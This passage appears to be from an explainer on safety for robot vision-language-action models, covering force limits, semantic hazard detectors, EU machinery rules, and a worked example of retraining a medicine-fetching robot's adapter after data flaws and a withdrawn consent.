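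The safe force limit depends on what the robot is holding. A 20-newton push exerts 0.2 megapascals through one square centimetre of a padded gripper but 20 megapascals through one square millimetre of a knife's edge, so a limit that makes the gripper safe to touch doesn't make a blade-first handover safe.

A physical limiter that measures only motion and contact also can't detect harms that depend on what an action means. If a robot hands someone the wrong box of tablets at 0.1 metres per second, its speed, force and position can be exactly the same as with the right box. The same measurements wouldn't show that fetching those tablets at eight each morning discloses an illness.

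Detectors can cover some dangers of this kind. Gong and colleagues describe SAFE-Dict, which looks for safety-related concepts in a VLA's internal signals and flags unsafe states while the robot runs. *Graph-Fused Vision-Language-Action Models for Semantically Safe Dual-Robot Control via Control Barrier Functions* adds a filter for actions such as carrying liquids above electronics. *VLSA* (2025) adds a safety layer to an existing VLA without retraining it. But any such system has to recognise the situation first, so a filter that misidentifies a laptop as a tray won't stop the robot from carrying water over it.

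### What EU machinery law will require

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will apply from 20 January 2027 and replace the 2006 Machinery Directive. Its essential requirements, in Annex III, include the reliability of control systems and the machine's stopping functions. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A learned person detector that triggers the emergency stop could fall into this category, but a VLA that only chooses movements might not, because the rule concerns systems that ensure a safety function.

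The rules for high-risk AI in machines are still changing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force in July 2026, amends them. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, explains that the new law moves the technical requirements from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write those requirements. The Machinery Regulation's general health and safety requirements will apply in full from January regardless, but manufacturers don't yet have harmonised standards for AI under it.

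### One robot with three problems

Suppose an older couple has a robot that fetches one of two medicine boxes from a shelf. Its base model came from a manufacturer, and the couple's service company trained an adapter on 200 recordings made in their home. Three problems come up in the same week:

- In ten recordings, the operator swung the arm close to the man's face, and the robot now does the same.
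- The requested box was on the left in 150 of the recordings, and the robot often takes the left-hand box whichever one the couple names.
- Ines, a former carer who made 40 of the recordings, withdraws her consent.

The company should switch off the adapter at once, because the wrong medicine is dangerous and no force limit will detect it. It can then mostly solve all three problems by retraining the adapter from the original base. The order of the work matters because all of Ines's recordings happen to have the requested box on the right.

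| Change to the data | Left | Right | Share on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 50 | 75% |
| Delete Ines's 40 recordings | 150 | 10 | 94% |
| Delete the ten flawed recordings | 140 | 10 | 93% |
| Record 60 new examples with the box on the right | 140 | 70 | 67% |
| Leave out 70 of the "left" recordings | 70 | 70 | 50% |

Meeting the privacy request makes the shortcut worse, so the company should make the deletions first and then add counterexamples. It should test the robot with each box on each side before putting it back into use. It should also add a barcode reader that checks the box before the handover, because balanced data doesn't guarantee the right choice every time. A speed limit near people should stay on permanently. If the arm still swings too close to faces, the habit may come from the base model, so the next step would be safety training or redirection.

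The company must also delete the old adapter, its backups and Ines's recordings. But if the manufacturer also trained the base model on her recordings, retraining it for one person may cost too much. The case for approximate unlearning is strongest here, as a temporary measure until the manufacturer trains its next base model without her recordings.
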